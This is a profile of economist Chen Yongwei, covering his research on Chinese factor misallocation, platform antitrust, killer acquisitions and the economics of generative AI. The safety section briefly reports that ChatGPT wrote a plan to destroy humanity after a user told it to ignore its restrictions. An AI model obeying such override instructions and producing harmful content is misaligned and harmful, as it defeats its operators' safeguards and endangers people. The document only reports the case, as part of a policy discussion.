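# Chen Yongwei (陈永伟): economist and commentator on digital platforms and AI

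## Who is Chen Yongwei, and where has he worked and published?

Chen Yongwei (陈永伟) is a Chinese economist who writes about digital platforms, competition policy and artificial intelligence. In 2023 he was head of research at *Comparative Studies* (《比较》), an economics journal in Beijing. He is also a columnist for the *Economic Observer* (经济观察报), a Chinese business paper. His work on AI continues an earlier interest in whether officials or competitive markets should decide where resources go. In 2011 he measured what Chinese factories lose when prices direct capital to the wrong industries, and in 2023 he warned local governments against picking one AI product for firms to copy.

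Chen (2023) gives his position as head of the research department (研究部主管) and his title as researcher (研究员) in the author note to *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT"). The article is about generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, code or other content, and appeared in the philosophy and social sciences edition of the *Journal of Shandong University*.

*Comparative Studies* appears online through Caixin (财新网), a Chinese news site. Its fifth issue of 2026, dated 1 October, has a Nobel lecture on the economics of creative destruction and a study of economic and financial ties between China and Africa. It also has an essay on how market competition can form communities, 财新网's *通过市场竞争形成共同体* (2026), under the heading "comparative institutional analysis". The journal seems to be for readers who already know some economics and want to see it applied to institutions and policy. Chen was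 writing for it by 2018, when he and Xu Duo (许多) published an article there on AI's effect on employment.

The best evidence of Chen Yongwei's training is a 2011 study of Chinese manufacturing by a Chen Yongwei at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management and Hu Weimin (胡伟民), of the public finance department at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. The name is common, but the author note gives the same e-mail user name as the 2023 article, so this is very probably the same man. He thanks two Peking University professors, Zhang Weiying and Zhou Li'an, for their long-standing guidance, which suggests he was their student, though he lists no degree.

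Reports also credit him with an economics doctorate from Peking University (北京大学) and a post at its market and network economics research centre (市场与网络经济研究中心). The university lists the centre among the nine research centres of its National School of Development, but neither the doctorate nor the centre appears in either author note.

### The 2011 paper on misallocation

Chen and Hu (2011) examined how much more China's factories could produce with the machines, workers and materials they already had. Their paper, *价格扭曲、要素错配和效率损失* ("Price Distortion, Factor Misallocation and Efficiency Loss"), appeared in the economics journal 《经济学(季刊)》.

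In an invented example, a steelmaker can borrow at 4%, perhaps because a bank favours it, while a vehicle maker has to pay 14%. Each sensibly keeps buying equipment until the last purchase only just covers the cost of the loan. The steelmaker's last million yuan of equipment therefore adds about 40,000 yuan a year to output, and the vehicle maker's adds about 140,000. Moving one million yuan from steel to vehicles would add about 100,000 yuan of output a year without any new capital. Economists call this misallocation, and it can also happen with labour or raw materials.

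Nobody publishes a list of such hidden subsidies and penalties. Chen and Hu treat them as if they were taxes on inputs, positive or negative, and work backwards from where the inputs ended up. For capital in industry *i* their measure is

$$\hat{\gamma}_{K_i} = \frac{K_i/K}{s_i\,\beta_{K_i}/\beta_K}$$

The numerator is the industry's actual share of all capital in manufacturing, and the denominator is the share it would have if every industry paid the same price for capital. This second share depends on the industry's share of total output ($s_i$) and on how strongly its output responds to capital ($\beta_{K_i}$), relative to the average for manufacturing ($\beta_K$). A result above 1 means the industry has more capital than it would under an efficient allocation, and below 1 means less. The measure is purely relative. If capital became 10% more expensive for every industry, the allocation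 would not change.

The data came from the National Bureau of Statistics' annual survey for 2001 to 2007, which covered all state-owned manufacturers and every other manufacturer with sales above 5 million yuan. Chen and Hu sorted the firms into 29 industries. To estimate how output responds to each input they used the Olley–Pakes method, which corrects for two awkward facts: productive firms choose to invest more, and weak firms drop out of the sample. Some of the results:

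| Industry | Capital, 2001 | Capital, 2007 | Labour, 2007 | Materials and other intermediate inputs, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 2.14 | 4.17 | 0.77 | 3.10 |
| Non-metallic mineral products | 1.84 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Transport equipment | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Computers, communications and electronics | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.51 |

The steel and vehicle example is close to what they found. In 2007 iron and steel had about four times its efficient share of capital, and transport equipment had about two fifths of its own. In their model the return on the last yuan of capital is inversely proportional to this ratio, so a yuan moved from steel to transport equipment would have earned roughly ten times as much. The gap between the two industries had also widened since 2001. By the same measure, though, steel had too few workers.

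The figure of ten is rough, because the estimated response of steel output to capital is quite imprecise, at 0.106 with a standard error of 0.054. If the true value were one standard error higher, steel's 4.17 would fall to about 2.8, which would still mean far too much capital but would be much less extreme.

To get from single industries to a total, Chen and Hu multiply the coefficients together, weighting each by the industry's size and by the importance of the input:

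$$\frac{Y}{Y_{\text{efficient}}} = \prod_i \left(\hat{\gamma}_{K_i}^{\,\beta_{K_i}}\;\hat{\gamma}_{L_i}^{\,\beta_{L_i}}\;\hat{\gamma}_{M_i}^{\,\beta_{M_i}}\right)^{s_i}$$

$Y$ is actual output, and $K$, $L$ and $M$ are capital, labour and intermediate inputs. If every coefficient is 1, the ratio is 1 and no output is lost. One industry's surplus can't cancel another's shortage, because the formula works like a geometric average, which unevenness always lowers.

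The size of the loss depends heavily on the exponents. Suppose two industries are the same size, but one has 1.5 times its efficient share of an input and the other has half its efficient share. If the input is capital, with a typical exponent of 0.15, the loss is about 2% of output. If the input is materials, with an exponent of 0.7, the loss is nearly 10%. This helps explain why Chen and Hu single out raw materials, which make up most intermediate inputs, as the main drag on manufacturing.

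They estimate that, overall, misallocation between industries left a gap of about 15% between Chinese manufacturing's actual and potential output. In the conclusion they widen this to 15–20%. The gap grew in almost every year from 2001, but they acknowledge that part of that trend may come from the survey itself. It grew from about 159,000 firms to about 321,000, and many of the added firms were small.

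They also broke down growth over the period by source. Manufacturing value added rose by about 21.5% a year on average, with 16.2 points coming from more inputs and 5.3 from higher productivity. Changes in price distortions reduced growth by about a third of a point a year, although they raised it in the final year.

Chen and Hu recommend letting input prices reflect supply, demand and scarcity. The government was already restructuring industry, mostly by ordering inefficient plants to close or merge, but they object that this leaves inputs underpriced. The surviving firms go on using underpriced resources, and with fewer rivals some of them can bargain for even lower prices. Underpriced raw materials also make resource-heavy industries look profitable, which draws in capital and workers that would produce more elsewhere.

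The 15% is a rough estimate. The method counts every departure from the model's ideal shares as a price distortion, but some could have other causes, such as the years it takes to move capital out of a shrinking industry, or company accounts that poorly reflect what equipment is worth. Chen and Hu also assume that the prices of finished goods are undistorted, on the grounds that China reformed product markets much sooner than input markets. On the other hand, they measure only misallocation between industries. Any misallocation within an industry, such as between an efficient and an inefficient steelmaker, would add to the 15%.

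He Jingtong, Wang Zhen and Wei Zhe (2022) later estimated a smaller gap of the same order, about 9.3%, in *资本产出率扭曲、投资结构优化与经济稳定增长* ("Capital-Output Ratio Distortion, Investment Structure Optimisation and Stable Economic Growth"). They studied 2004 to 2020 and counted only misallocated capital, while Chen and Hu also counted labour and materials. They also used a different method, so the two figures don't show whether allocation had improved. Both studies found that too much investment went to industries that use it badly and too little to those that use it well.

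### Journals and the newspaper column

By 2018 Chen was publishing on the digital economy. Besides the *Comparative Studies* article on employment, he wrote a survey that year of recent economic research on AI for the *Journal of Dongbei University of Finance and Economics* (《东北财经大学学报》). He published in that journal at least twice more.

In 2022 Chen wrote about topics then in the technology news. With Cheng Hua (程华), he compared the economy of the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds, with the real one. He also wrote alone on Web 3.0, a loose name for plans to rebuild the internet so that users own more of what they make there. In the 2023 article, he refers to the Web 3.0 piece for the point that good user-made content tends to be scarce because skill and incentives are limited, then presents generative AI as a new source of supply.

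Chen also published a journal article in 2022 on killer acquisitions, in which a large company buys a young firm to stop it from becoming a competitor. He writes his journal articles for other economists and policy specialists, and his *Economic Observer* column for general readers.

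## What has he argued about platforms, mergers and monopoly?

In 2023 Chen argued that generative AI would probably strengthen the largest technology companies, because few other firms could afford to train a model and those companies had found a way to benefit from start-ups without buying them. He still thought existing competition law was adequate. His argument draws on the economics of platforms, which are businesses that connect two or more groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and set the rules for how they interact.

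### Why platforms trouble competition law

A food-delivery app is more useful to diners when it has more restaurants, and more useful to restaurants when it has more diners. Economists call this a network effect. It can push a market towards one or two large platforms, because a newcomer needs diners to attract restaurants and restaurants to attract diners. The app may charge diners nothing and earn its money from restaurants' commissions, so a low price for diners or a high commission for restaurants doesn't by itself show whether the platform faces competition.

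Free services make a standard test hard to apply. Before regulators can call a firm dominant, they have to decide which market it dominates. They often imagine a single seller of the product who raises the price slightly, usually by 5–10%. If enough customers would leave to make the rise unprofitable, the market must be wider than that product. This doesn't work when the product is free, because 5% of zero is zero. Li Lingfang, Li Zhuopai, Fu Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *平台经济反垄断监管* ("Antitrust Regulation of the Platform Economy"), point out that starting to charge for a free product is different in kind from raising an existing price. It may drive away people who would have accepted a small price rise, which makes the market look too wide and the firm too small. One alternative is to imagine a small fall in quality. China's Supreme People's Court encouraged this in a dispute over instant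 messaging between the internet companies Qihoo and Tencent.

This step can strongly affect the outcome of a case. In an American case that Li and colleagues examine, Epic, the maker of *Fortnite*, accused Apple of monopolising the distribution of iPhone apps and payments within them. Apple replied that the market was video games on every kind of device. The judge defined the market as mobile game transactions, found that Apple had no monopoly there, and rejected most of Epic's claims.

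A platform can run a market and also sell its own goods in it, as the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission (2021) noted in its *关于平台经济领域的反垄断指南* ("Antitrust Guidelines for the Platform Economy"). Chen reportedly wrote about this duality of firm and market (企业—市场二重性) around 2018. Hou Liyang (2024) warns in *平台形态演变视域下垄断行为的异化与因应* ("Changing Monopolistic Conduct as Platforms Evolve") that a platform can use its power to organise the market to raise its own profits. It might put its own products at the top of the search results, for example. Hou doubts that ordinary antitrust law can deal with this, and wants to ban the very largest platforms from favouring themselves.

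The economic models that Li and colleagues review give less clear-cut results. In one, stopping a platform from selling its own goods can leave society worse off, even if the platform can copy its sellers, because customers lose the better products it would have offered. In others, a platform that earns more from its own sales charges other sellers lower commissions to keep them.

For years, according to Gao Wei's *平台监管的新公用事业理论* ("A New Public Utility Theory of Platform Regulation"), China took a "tolerant and prudent" approach to internet companies, with almost no effective antitrust enforcement. The Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, but by late October 2020 regulators had not publicly punished any Chinese internet company under it.

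The change came that December, when the Communist Party's Politburo and the annual economic work conference called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital", as Kawashima Fujio (2022) recounts in *中国におけるデジタルプラットフォーム事業者の規制強化* ("Tighter Regulation of Digital Platform Operators in China"). The platform guidelines followed in February 2021. In April regulators fined the shopping giant Alibaba $2.75 billion for abusing its dominance, according to Verfassungsblog's *Alibaba* (2021). Alibaba had restricted its merchants from selling on rival platforms.

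### Killer acquisitions

Chen's 2022 article, *扼杀式并购* ("Killer Acquisitions"), came out early in this stricter period. Subtitled "controversies and countermeasures", it deals with a much-disputed subject.

An invented example shows why a firm might buy a rival only to shelve its product. An established firm expects to earn 100 million yuan from its product. A start-up needs another 15 million to finish a competing one, which would then bring in 25 million and cut the established firm's profit to 60 million. The start-up is therefore worth 10 million to its founders, but the established firm would pay up to 40 million to avoid the competition, so any price in between suits both. Once it owns the start-up, the established firm could sell both products, but if that adds only 10 million to its earnings, finishing the second isn't worth the 15 million. It drops the project, and customers go on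 paying the old price.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, whose research Chen cites, looked for this pattern among drug companies. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the acquired project was less likely to succeed when the buyer's projects overlapped with the start-up's, especially if the buyer already had a lot of market power. Software acquisitions are harder to judge, because a platform that closes a start-up's app and moves the engineers to its own app may have eliminated a rival, improved its product, or both.

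Such deals easily escape review because the duty to notify regulators usually depends on the firms' sales, and a start-up may have hardly any. Guo Chuankai (2023), in *数字经济领域扼杀性并购的反垄断规制* ("Antitrust Regulation of Killer Acquisitions in the Digital Economy"), wants a separate notification rule for them and a list of super-platforms whose purchases would get closer attention. Companies could still defend a deal by showing that it helps innovation. Hou would shift the burden of proof to the buyer.

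*平台扼杀式并购的反垄断悖论* (2024) ("The Antitrust Paradox of Platform Killer Acquisitions") argues that a blanket ban may mean fewer start-ups get funded, because many investors hope to sell to a larger company. It adds that a takeover can help turn an invention into a product on a large scale. It opposes both special notification thresholds and a reversed burden of proof. In the example above, a ban would help customers only if somebody had still been willing to fund the start-up.

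By 2023 Chen was using the term "killer acquisition" more loosely. He called such deals a common way for technology giants to enter a new market, by buying a start-up that was already doing well there. A company that buys for that reason wants to keep offering the product. The deal may still reduce competition, since the giant might otherwise have entered as a rival, but this is a different problem from the shelved drug and may need a different remedy.

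### The cost of entering generative AI

Chen wrote that competition economists had long admired William Baumol's theory of contestable markets. In the usual example, the only airline on a route can't charge much if a competitor could quickly enter, undercut it, and leave once fares fell. Some later scholars took this to mean that a market works efficiently as long as no law or official keeps newcomers out.

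Chen used generative AI as a counterexample. Firms faced no legal barrier to entry, and the returns looked high. Researchers had published the training methods and the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. Yet few firms entered, because hardly any besides the giants could afford the training. Microsoft had built OpenAI a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors for GPT-3, the model that came before ChatGPT.

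Chen lists 20 well-known generative AI products in the article. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind made nine of them, OpenAI and Microsoft seven (one with the chipmaker Nvidia), and Facebook two. The other two, the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, came from smaller companies. Image generators were probably cheaper to build than the biggest language models, which had over 500 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The image generators of known size on the list had 12 billion and 20 billion. So newcomers seem to have entered where it cost least, which fits his explanation, though a list of well-known products doesn't measure market share.

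The example works against the loose reading of contestability but less well against Baumol's theory. In that theory, a high cost of entry does no harm if the entrant can recover the money when it leaves, as an airline can by moving the plane to another route. The harm comes from sunk costs, which the entrant can't recover. A firm whose model fails can sell its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on electricity and researchers' time, and an outdated model is worth little. The barrier Chen describes is probably real, but he doesn't separate the costs a failed entrant could recover from those it couldn't. He was also writing roughly three months after ChatGPT's release, when it would have been hard to tell a lasting barrier from a slow start.

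Most of the barrier Chen described soon disappeared for companies that only want to adapt a model and sell a service. The Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of its V3 model, which are the parameters as they stand after training, so these companies no longer have to train a model from scratch. A company that wants to build a leading model of its own still has to pay for the research and the failed attempts. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, but that figure assumes a rental price for the chips and leaves out earlier research and experiments, so a newcomer could not have built the same model for that sum.

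### Partnerships in place of takeovers

Chen also thought the giants had changed tactics because regulators were now watching killer acquisitions. Microsoft and Google had each partnered with a smaller, innovative company instead of buying one. Microsoft, for example, worked with OpenAI without taking a controlling stake. Chen considered this clearly better than a takeover for avoiding scrutiny, and said it could also shield the larger company from the smaller one's risks. He expected regulators to have trouble classifying such arrangements legally.

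He gives no direct evidence that avoiding regulators was the motive, and there are other explanations. Microsoft first invested in 2019, when a non-profit controlled OpenAI, so a takeover may never have been possible. OpenAI also needed enormous computing power, which Microsoft could sell it.

His claim about the effect was better supported, at least in Britain. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under British merger rules. It believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken outright control.

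That January, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with another AI developer, Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for the developers to change cloud provider, and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The staff did not find that anyone had broken the law. Both harms could occur even if the cloud company didn't own a majority of the developer's shares, so a regulator who looks only at ownership could miss them.

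If Chen was right about the motive, his observation also counts against a blanket ban on buying start-ups. Companies that couldn't buy them would have even more reason to sign partnerships, which regulators find harder to classify.

### Tying, self-preferencing and the choice of remedy

Chen asked whether Microsoft's bundling of ChatGPT with Azure, its cloud computing service, was tying, in which a firm makes customers take one product to get another. He also asked whether Google would be favouring its own service over its rivals' if it connected its chatbot, Bard, to its search engine. He left both questions open because he saw no essential difference between these practices and what platforms already did.

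The legal categories are old, but the answers aren't obvious. Anyone bringing a tying case against Microsoft would have to show that the chatbot and the cloud service are separate products, that Microsoft dominates the market for one of them, and that customers had no real choice but to take both. For Google, the nearest precedent is a 2017 decision that Li and colleagues describe. The European Commission found that Google had given its own shopping comparison service an unfair advantage and placed competing services lower in its search results. Google could reply that a chatbot that answers questions is a better search engine, not a separate service. As in Epic's case against Apple, the definition of the market might decide the outcome.

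Chen thought existing law could handle competition in generative AI, at least for the time being, and did not want a new statute. He wanted official guidelines and judicial interpretations to explain how the law applied. Where the market looked unusual, in its high cost of entry and its partnerships, he wanted regulators to work through actual cases first and base the guidance on that experience.

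Other Chinese writers on platforms have gone further. In *平台经济领域反垄断的趋势、挑战与应对* ("Antitrust in the Platform Economy"), Wang Xianlin and Fang Xiang (2021) agreed that the basic framework still worked and warned against swinging from too little regulation to too much, but also wanted gradual changes to the law. Gao would treat large digital companies as a new kind of public utility, with an independent regulator and a duty not to discriminate between users. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 is closer to Gao's approach, since it sets duties in advance for the largest platforms.

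Chen's remedy suits partnerships fairly well. Under China's Anti-Monopoly Law, regulators can already treat a deal as a merger if one company gains control or decisive influence over another by contract, so guidelines could explain which terms of an AI partnership give a company that control or influence. The drawback is delay. Epic's lawsuit against Apple, for example, lasted from August 2020 to January 2024.

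Guidelines would do much less to lower the cost of entry, because training a model is expensive even if every company obeys competition law. To reduce that cost, Chen looked to industrial policy, including support for computing infrastructure and open-source software.

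## How did he come to write about AI, and what did he say when ChatGPT appeared?

Chen was writing about AI and jobs almost five years before ChatGPT appeared. A first version of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Chen and Xu, 2018) was ready by 2 February 2018. By Chen's later account, it was one of many studies that used a method from two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, and reached much the same conclusion, that the jobs easiest to automate were those that needed the least skill and education. In "Beyond ChatGPT" (2023), he wrote that generative AI had put this conclusion in serious doubt.

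That article also draws on his other early work. He cites his 2018 survey of the economics of AI for the general point that the technology creates problems as well as benefits. One of the first uses he suggested for generative AI came from the metaverse, his subject in 2022. Virtual worlds need huge numbers of slightly different three-dimensional people and objects, and human designers are expensive.

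He visited all the web pages he cites on 27 February 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so he was mostly making forecasts.

### What generative AI adds

Chen uses "analytical AI" for earlier systems that extract information from data and predict trends, such as a bank's software for estimating whether a borrower will repay. Economists called these systems "prediction machines", and people still had to do most of the other work. Generative AI can predict, make a judgement, and produce the letter, design or computer code that follows from that judgement.

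He thought consumers would get more, better and more varied products, and more free time, since AI could do much of their paperwork. For producers, he expected faster automation, new ideas from combinations of old ones, and new data.

A hypothetical insurance office shows why the first might matter. A clerk spends an hour on each claim: 10 minutes checking for fraud, 20 deciding what to pay and 30 writing to the customer. If analytical AI takes over the fraud check, the clerk can handle 20% more claims. If generative AI drafts the whole job and the clerk takes 10 minutes to check it, the clerk can handle six times as many claims, but only 50% more if checking takes 40 minutes.

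Chen expected the technology to link several steps and produce a result without a human decision in between. In the same article, he warns that language models produce whatever best fits the user's words, whether or not it is true. The gain from automating a whole workflow therefore depends a lot on how much work it takes to catch the mistakes, which he doesn't estimate.

The second effect comes from a branch of growth economics that treats new ideas as combinations of existing ones. The number of combinations grows very quickly. For example, 100 chemical ingredients make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Nobody can test them all, so a machine that picks out the promising ones could speed up research. Chen's main example is medicine, where he puts the average cost of a new drug at $2.6 billion and the development time at 12 years. He says Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop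 a treatment for fibrosis, a scarring of tissue, in 21 days, but that was the time needed to find a candidate molecule. Most of the 12 years goes on later steps such as trials in patients.

His best-known example, DeepMind's AlphaFold, also shows that the line between the two kinds of AI is blurry. AlphaFold predicted 214 million protein structures, about 35% of them with the accuracy of an experiment. Chen counts it as generative AI, but predicting a structure that already exists in nature looks more like the work of a prediction machine. Some of the scientific progress he credits to generative AI may therefore have come from the older kind.

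The third effect is synthetic data, which AI generates for training other AI. According to a supplier Chen cites, paying a person to label one image costs $6, while a synthetic image costs six cents. He also says synthetic data avoid privacy problems because they contain no real people. But in his section on privacy, he cites research in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered training images from image generators, which suggests that real photographs could also end up in a "synthetic" dataset.

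### Which jobs are exposed

Before ChatGPT, economists mostly expected automation to replace routine work, meaning tasks that follow fixed rules. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study added three abilities that machines lacked: social intelligence, creativity, and the perception and dexterity to handle physical objects. They scored 702 American occupations and put 47% of jobs at high risk over the next decade or two. (Chen says 47% of occupations, which is different, because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand.)

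Chen argued that ChatGPT was creative and had shown good social intelligence in conversation. If so, two of the three protections had weakened. The third would still protect cleaners and builders' labourers, but would do little for people who work with documents all day.

As a first check, he took ten kinds of work that experts had told the news site *Business Insider* were most at risk from ChatGPT, and looked up Frey and Osborne's older estimates of how likely machines were to take over each one. They had no estimate for traders, and for some of the others he used the estimate for a similar occupation.

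| Work at risk from ChatGPT | Chance of automation, 2013 estimate | Occupation Chen used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.44% | Primary school teachers |
| Technical staff | 1.1% | Industrial engineers |
| Media workers | 1.5% | Multimedia producers |
| Finance staff | 1.6% | |
| Legal workers | 3.5% | |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | |
| Customer service staff | 55% | |
| Market research analysts | 61% | |
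| Accountants | 94% | |

Chen concluded that, apart from customer service and a few others, these were skilled, well-paid jobs that Frey and Osborne had considered safe. The table supports him on teachers and designers, but not on accountants or market research analysts.

The 3.5% figure for legal work is also misleading, because it is Frey and Osborne's figure for lawyers. *Business Insider* meant paralegals and legal assistants, whose risk of automation they put at 94%. They also gave computer programmers 48%, far above the figure for industrial engineers that stands in for technical staff. The older forecast was therefore less wrong about office work than Chen suggests.

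His second piece of evidence, a study by Ali Zarifhonarvar, is better. Zarifhonarvar compared ChatGPT's abilities with the official descriptions of hundreds of occupations. Of 126 professional categories, 95 were fully exposed, 9 partly and 22 not at all. Of 51 elementary categories, such as cleaners and labourers, none were fully exposed, 35 partly and 16 not at all. Chen took this as a sign that unemployment among white-collar workers and graduates might need particular attention.

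Exposure isn't the same as job loss, however. If AI halves the time a translator needs for each page, the translator is highly exposed. An agency might then dismiss half its translators, or cut its prices and find twice as many customers.

Later research in China supports Chen's view of which workers are exposed to AI but is less alarming about total employment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2024), Jia Peng and Du Yang surveyed Chinese urban workers' data and found that AI affected professional and technical staff most and manufacturing workers less. They thought a significant short-term effect on overall employment in China was unlikely, partly because China has a different mix of jobs from the United States.

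Employment records from elsewhere are mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues studied American payroll data and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) followed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Both findings could be right, because a company that stops hiring beginners may leave the pay and hours of its existing staff largely unchanged.

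Chen instead thought older workers with long experience would have the most trouble, because AI could replace what they had spent years learning and they knew little outside their field. The American data so far suggest that experience protects workers. The young may be more at risk because the simple tasks companies give to beginners are the ones AI does best.

Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), two Peking University economists, review this research in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* ("How Does Progress in AI Affect Inequality?"). They conclude that the effect depends on several factors that exposure scores leave out, including whether firms adopt AI and how they reorganise work. They want more research on young people and entry-level jobs.

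Chen had complained that early economic research confused AI with automation, since analytical AI could replace only a small part of most jobs. Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026) make a similar complaint in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* ("AI's Self-Learning Ability, Employment Shock and Statutory Working Hours"), but take a more pessimistic view. They see AI's ability to teach itself as the important difference, and when they add it to a standard model of automation, the expected effect on jobs gets worse. This result is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how many jobs will be lost.

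### Help for workers, and who should pay

Chen expected new jobs to eventually replace many of the old ones, as in earlier technological revolutions, but thought people might not have the skills for them. He wanted the government to help service industries, especially work that gives people emotional support, which he thought would be hardest for AI to replace. He also wanted lifelong training and more gig work, because he expected people to work shorter hours and change jobs more often.

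He borrowed the idea of a "job mortgage" from the American computer scientist Jerry Kaplan as a way to pay for retraining. A laid-off translator, for example, could borrow the cost of a nursing course and repay the loan from a nurse's wages. A hospital could make a provisional offer before the course began, and the government could give the hospital a subsidy or tax relief for the people it hired. If future wages are the lender's only security, the lender loses money when a course doesn't lead to a job, so it has good reason not to fund such courses. But it also has reason to turn away the older workers Chen was most worried about, because they have fewer years left to repay.

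For people who still couldn't find work, Chen proposed an income paid for by a tax on companies that use AI on a large scale. Companies that hired people instead would pay less. If AI eventually created enough wealth, the tax could fund a basic income for everyone.

This tax fits awkwardly with his 2011 study of misallocation, since it would make an input more expensive in some industries than in others. Deciding which companies it covers would also be hard, now that ordinary office software contains AI. A general tax on profits would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't give companies the same reason to keep workers. Chen seems to have accepted some loss of efficiency in return for more jobs.

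He did have a reason to look to companies for the money, because he expected the gains to go mainly to owners of capital. He pointed out that OpenAI's valuation had risen from $14 billion in 2021 to $29 billion in early 2023. Microsoft's market value had jumped by $80 billion on the day it announced that ChatGPT would be part of its search engine and browser. But these figures reflect what investors expected to earn, and a government can't tax profits that companies haven't made yet.

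Other Chinese economists have put more weight on working hours and welfare. Bai and colleagues want the government to shorten the legal working week in planned steps, to share the remaining work among more people. Chen expected hours to fall anyway and wanted more flexible jobs to suit the shorter hours. The labour economist Cai Fang, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment*, calls for improving social welfare and the household registration system, which ties many public services to where a person is registered. These reforms matter for Chen's plan too, because gig workers in China often lack the insurance that comes with a regular job, and many live far from where they are registered.

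### How China should compete

After ChatGPT's success, some local governments offered support to firms that would build a Chinese equivalent. Chen objected that this was picking winners. He argued that the technology was changing so fast that a company paid to copy ChatGPT might commit to a method that others were about to replace. He cited the Soviet Union, which tried to copy American semiconductors in the 1960s, damaged its own research and stayed behind.

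He preferred to fund things that any competitor could use, such as research into chips and quantum computing, a national cloud computing network, and Chinese open-source communities where programmers share their work. Chinese companies could already use foreign open-source software, but they had little say in how it developed and might lose access if relations between countries got worse.

Chen also suggested an agency like DARPA, the American military research agency that funds risky projects. It would be fairly independent, and its project managers would bring together people from companies, universities and government who otherwise compete or rarely meet. Such an agency has to choose projects, so it can't entirely avoid picking winners. It can reduce the danger by funding several rival approaches and stopping the ones that fail, but Chen doesn't discuss this.

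His warning about copying a product has held up better than his worry about using foreign designs. He feared that if Chinese developers simply followed existing algorithms and architectures, including the Transformer, they would struggle to overtake anyone. DeepSeek's V3 is a Transformer, but the company improved the design to make it cheaper to train and run, and by the end of 2024 V3 was competing with leading American models.

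More computing also uses more electricity, which Chen lists among the drawbacks of generative AI. He says training GPT-3 used 190,000 kilowatt-hours and produced 149.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The electricity figure is almost certainly too low. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues estimated 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly seven times as much, and 552 tonnes.

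Chen's other numbers point the same way. He gives the total computation as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one such unit is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second. That makes about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ calculations. The chips he names, Nvidia's V100s, can do at most about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ a second each and draw about 300 watts:

$$\frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{1.25\times10^{14}\ \text{per second}} \approx 2.5\times10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 700{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}$$

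At 0.3 kilowatts, that comes to about 210,000 kilowatt-hours. Chen's figure would therefore be right only if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum throughout and cooling used no electricity. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Patterson and colleagues put the actual speed at about a fifth of the maximum.

### Safety, copyright and new rules

Chen discusses safety mainly as a matter of harmful content and misuse. He thought ChatGPT's false answers could mislead people more than a search engine's would, because ChatGPT answered directly and gave no sources. Criminals could use generative AI to fake text, pictures and video for fraud, threats or defamation. Models could also leak personal information from their training data, as GPT-2 had done.

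On ethics, Chen discusses bias and improper output. In one test, ChatGPT wrote that only white men would become scientists, and an image generator drew almost only white people when asked for lawyers and chief executives. Chen also mentions that ChatGPT would write a plan to destroy humanity if a user told it to ignore its restrictions, which he presents as a case of a user getting around the rules on what a chatbot may say.

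The article does not separately discuss humans losing control of AI. This omission is notable because Chen also says generative AI may be a turning point towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task instead of one. He mentions AI's ability to act without a human decision only as a way to speed up production.

He wanted officials to deal with false information, security and privacy by interpreting the existing rules first, and to make new laws only where those rules failed. China already had several rules that applied, including some on "deep synthesis" (AI-made text, images, sound and video) that had taken effect that January.

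The government moved faster than that. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. The measures make providers responsible for using lawful training data and for preventing discrimination and illegal content. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

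Still, the result was fairly close to what Chen wanted. The Interim Measures are administrative rules under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, not a new AI statute. The final version was also milder than the draft, which had required generated content to be true and accurate. Providers now have to take effective steps to make the content more accurate and reliable, a duty that a language model's developer can meet. The measures also exempt research and internal tools that the public can't use, which leaves companies free to try different technical approaches.

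Chen wanted new rules most of all on copyright. He asked when developers may train on other people's work without permission, and whether anyone can own what a model produces. He saw a case for some protection, since developers spend huge sums on their models, but thought the law should also consider how original the work was. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with Stable Diffusion was protected by copyright, and that the rights belonged to the user, who had chosen the prompts and settings, and not to the company that had developed the model.
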